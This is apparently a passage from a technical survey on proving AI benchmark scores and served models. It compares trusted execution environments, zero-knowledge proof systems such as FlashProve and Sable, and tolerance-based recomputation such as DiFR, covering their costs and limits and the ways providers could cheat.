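The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that include attempts to provoke harmful replies). The table compares it with three setups outside a TEE.

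| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 processor cores, 4-bit | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Inference in the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without a TEE ($2.61 to $0.12). Isolation made the model only 10% slower on the same number of cores. The rest of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU and from renting a larger machine to hold the TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as 5 times with GPUs that support TEEs, but they did not test one.

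The prototype is affordable for multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be a few tokens long. A 500-task agent benchmark with 20,000 tokens per task would cost $580 and take one such machine about two months.

The design also lets a developer audit a compressed copy and serve the original. A TEE does the compression and signs the digests of both versions, which proves that one came from the other but not that they would get the same score. In the prototype's tests, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 points higher on MMLU than the 4-bit copy in the TEE. Some of that gap may be due to formatting, since leaving out replies that the grader couldn't parse raises the 4-bit copy's score to 57.4%.

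The audit depends on trusting the hardware vendor, which for the prototype is Amazon. A vendor that signed a false measurement could vouch for an audit that never happened. The developer could repeat the audit on several vendors' hardware and let each user decide which vendor to trust, but then a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the weights and the questions.

Physical attacks are another weakness. Schnabl and colleagues argue that encrypted memory keeps out attackers who can touch the machine. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes the protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited and recommends enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Physical attacks matter most when a developer tests its model in its own data center, because the developer controls the hardware and has the most to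 gain from a false score. The report also describes current TEEs as generally impractical for frontier models whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, which here are the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value computed from the weights that ties the developer to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, the developer then publishes a proof that weights matching the commitment produce that answer from the given prompt.

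Checking a calculation can be far cheaper than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large matrices, $A$ and $B$, gives $C$. Instead of multiplying them again, a checker can choose a random vector $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If all the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2 billion, a wrong $C$ passes at most about once in 2 billion tries. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random tests that don't require the checker to see the weights.

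In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zkSNARKs to benchmark scores. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without contacting the person who made it. Their software converts the model into a list of arithmetic constraints, runs the benchmark normally, and then proves that the model produced each output. The developer can either publish all the proofs, so that anyone can calculate the score, or add a further proof that reveals only the score.

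The method was practical only for tiny models. Each proof took 0.3 seconds for a simple network with 3,600 parameters. For nanoGPT, a language model that South's team ran with 250,000 parameters, each proof took 2,781 seconds and needed a 219 GB key file, though checking it took under 3 seconds. Each token needs its own proof, so proving a 200-token answer would take one machine more than six days.

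South and colleagues suggest that a provider could send answers immediately and prove only those that a user challenges. For each challenge, the provider would have to show that weights with the published digest give the same answer, to within a stated accuracy. This would verify only the challenged answer, but if the provider secretly used a cheaper model on 5% of requests, 60 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests.

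### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Proof systems have since become fast enough for full-sized models. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes one system, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduces a newer one. The figures below for zkLLM and zkGPT come from *Sable*.

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
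| zkLLM, 2024 | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the one-time commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check. Generating proofs needs 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

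FlashProve's default setting proves too little to verify a benchmark score. As Solberg describes it, each proof covers a single token and shows that it was the model's top choice after the preceding text. On a multiple-choice question, that could prove that the model chose the final letter, but not that it wrote the reasoning before it, which a stronger model could have written. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply, but against a looser rule than greedy decoding. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete.

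Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random sampling and where the model stopped. Proving 4,096 tokens costs $0.064, so proving answers of that length to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions would cost about $13. The proofs leak enough information that someone could work out the weights after about 19,000 of them, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with integer arithmetic, because a proof needs an exact calculation and ordinary inference rounds differently from one setup to another. The proven score therefore belongs to the integer version, not to the BF16 model that a developer may have tested. On Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores changed much less, staying within 1.6 points of BF16 on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K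 for two Qwen3 models. A developer who wants to prove a score has to publish the integer model's result and, if customers are to rely on it, serve that version. But rounding no longer causes variation, because every correct implementation of the integer model gives the same text from the same prompt and seed.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the substitution by proving inference as providers normally run it, with ordinary number formats and random sampling. This work is at an earlier stage. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds, and part of the argument that the proof hides the model's weights is unfinished.

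A faster compromise is to check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals a random sample. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on Llama-2-7B. However, the check misses any cheating outside the sample.

Proving that a model produced a given text is not enough to prove an agent's score. South's team points out that a private proof of a coding score would also have to cover running the code and checking its output. A simpler option is to reveal the proven text to an auditor, who can replay its commands in a copy of the container.

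Errors in the proof software are a risk too. Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Recomputing with a tolerance

A verifier who has the weights can run the model again. If both sides use the same deterministic kernels on the same hardware, the verifier can require an exact match. Otherwise, rounding will change some tokens even when the provider is honest, so the verifier needs a rule for how much difference to accept.

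*DiFR* offers such a rule for sampled text. Many inference engines sample by adding a random number $g_i$, computed from a seed, to each token's $z$ value and taking the token with the highest total, $z_i+Tg_i$. A verifier who knows the seed can feed the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and calculate the same totals. If the provider claims token $c$ and the verifier's own choice is $v$, the deviation is

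$$d=(z_v+Tg_v)-(z_c+Tg_c)$$

The deviation $d$ is zero when the provider's token matches the verifier's, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. If the verifier's choice has a total of 7.31 and the provider's has 7.29, $d$ is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider's total were 5.20, $d$ would be 2.11, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps very large deviations, averages $d$ over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

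With false alarms limited to 1% of honest batches, the method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's record of earlier text in 8 bits, typically required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The check is faster than the original run because a model processes finished text roughly three to five times as fast as it generates it.

The method works less well when the honest runs come from different kinds of hardware. For Qwen3-30B, pooling runs from two GPU types widened the normal range so much that the standard test missed a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Honest runs in Hugging Face's transformers library deviated from vLLM about as much as runs with the 8-bit storage did, so the researchers left the transformers runs out of the main comparison. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore has to decide which differences between engines to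 allow. Because benchmark scores can vary a lot between engines, a wide tolerance could accept a setup that scores differently.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier who tested each of 198 answers separately would flag about two honest ones. Averaging over thousands of tokens can miss edits to the final letter of a few answers, because one bad token hardly changes the average. To catch such edits, a verifier should also look at the largest deviations.

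Other methods compare a small summary of the model's internal values instead of its tokens. *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and reports no errors in its tests, although *DiFR* finds that *TOPLOC*'s threshold misses compression. A variant in *DiFR* can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But internal values show only that the model processed the text, so a developer could have an expert write the answers, run them through the advertised model and submit genuine values.

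### How the methods compare

| | TEE | Cryptographic proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Weights and test code with these digests gave this score | Committed weights gave these outputs, usually in an integer version of the model | The outputs are close to those of a trusted copy |
| What users must trust | The hardware vendor, the test code and the machine's physical security | The cryptography and the checking software | The verifier, its copy of the weights and the tolerance |
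| Cost compared with ordinary inference | About 48 times in the 2025 prototype | About 40 to 95 times in the 2026 systems | Less than the original run |
| Can users match a served model to the tested one? | Yes, with a signed statement for each reply | Yes, with a proof for each reply or for random challenges | Yes, if the verifier has the weights and either the seed or greedy output |

For open-weight models, recomputation is the obvious first choice because it is inexpensive and anyone with suitable hardware can do it. An outsider can already send a host requests that use greedy decoding and compare the replies with those from a local copy. For closed models, recomputation would require the developer to give the verifier the weights, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) or a zero-knowledge proof is more realistic. A TEE can cover the whole test, including the grader, while a zero-knowledge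 proof is better for people who don't trust the hardware's owner or maker.

The evidence from any of these methods also has to cover the system prompt and safety filters, because a provider can change them without changing the weights.

### The same proof for a bad test or a lucky run

None of these methods checks whether the benchmark is sound. Faulty tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 rejected correct answers, and a TEE would have signed those wrong verdicts. A model that had memorized the answers would also get a valid proof.

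A proven run may also have an unusually high or low score. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the same 4-bit model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on MMLU in the three setups that used ordinary processors. They attribute the differences to random sampling. A developer could have obtained a genuine certificate for any of those scores.

A proof also applies only to the setup that was tested. The 16-bit model scored 58.9% on the GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues cite 66.7% for Llama with five worked examples in the prompt. A customer who saw a certificate for 51.4% would know which weights and test produced that score, but would have to run the model in their own setup to find out how well it does there.
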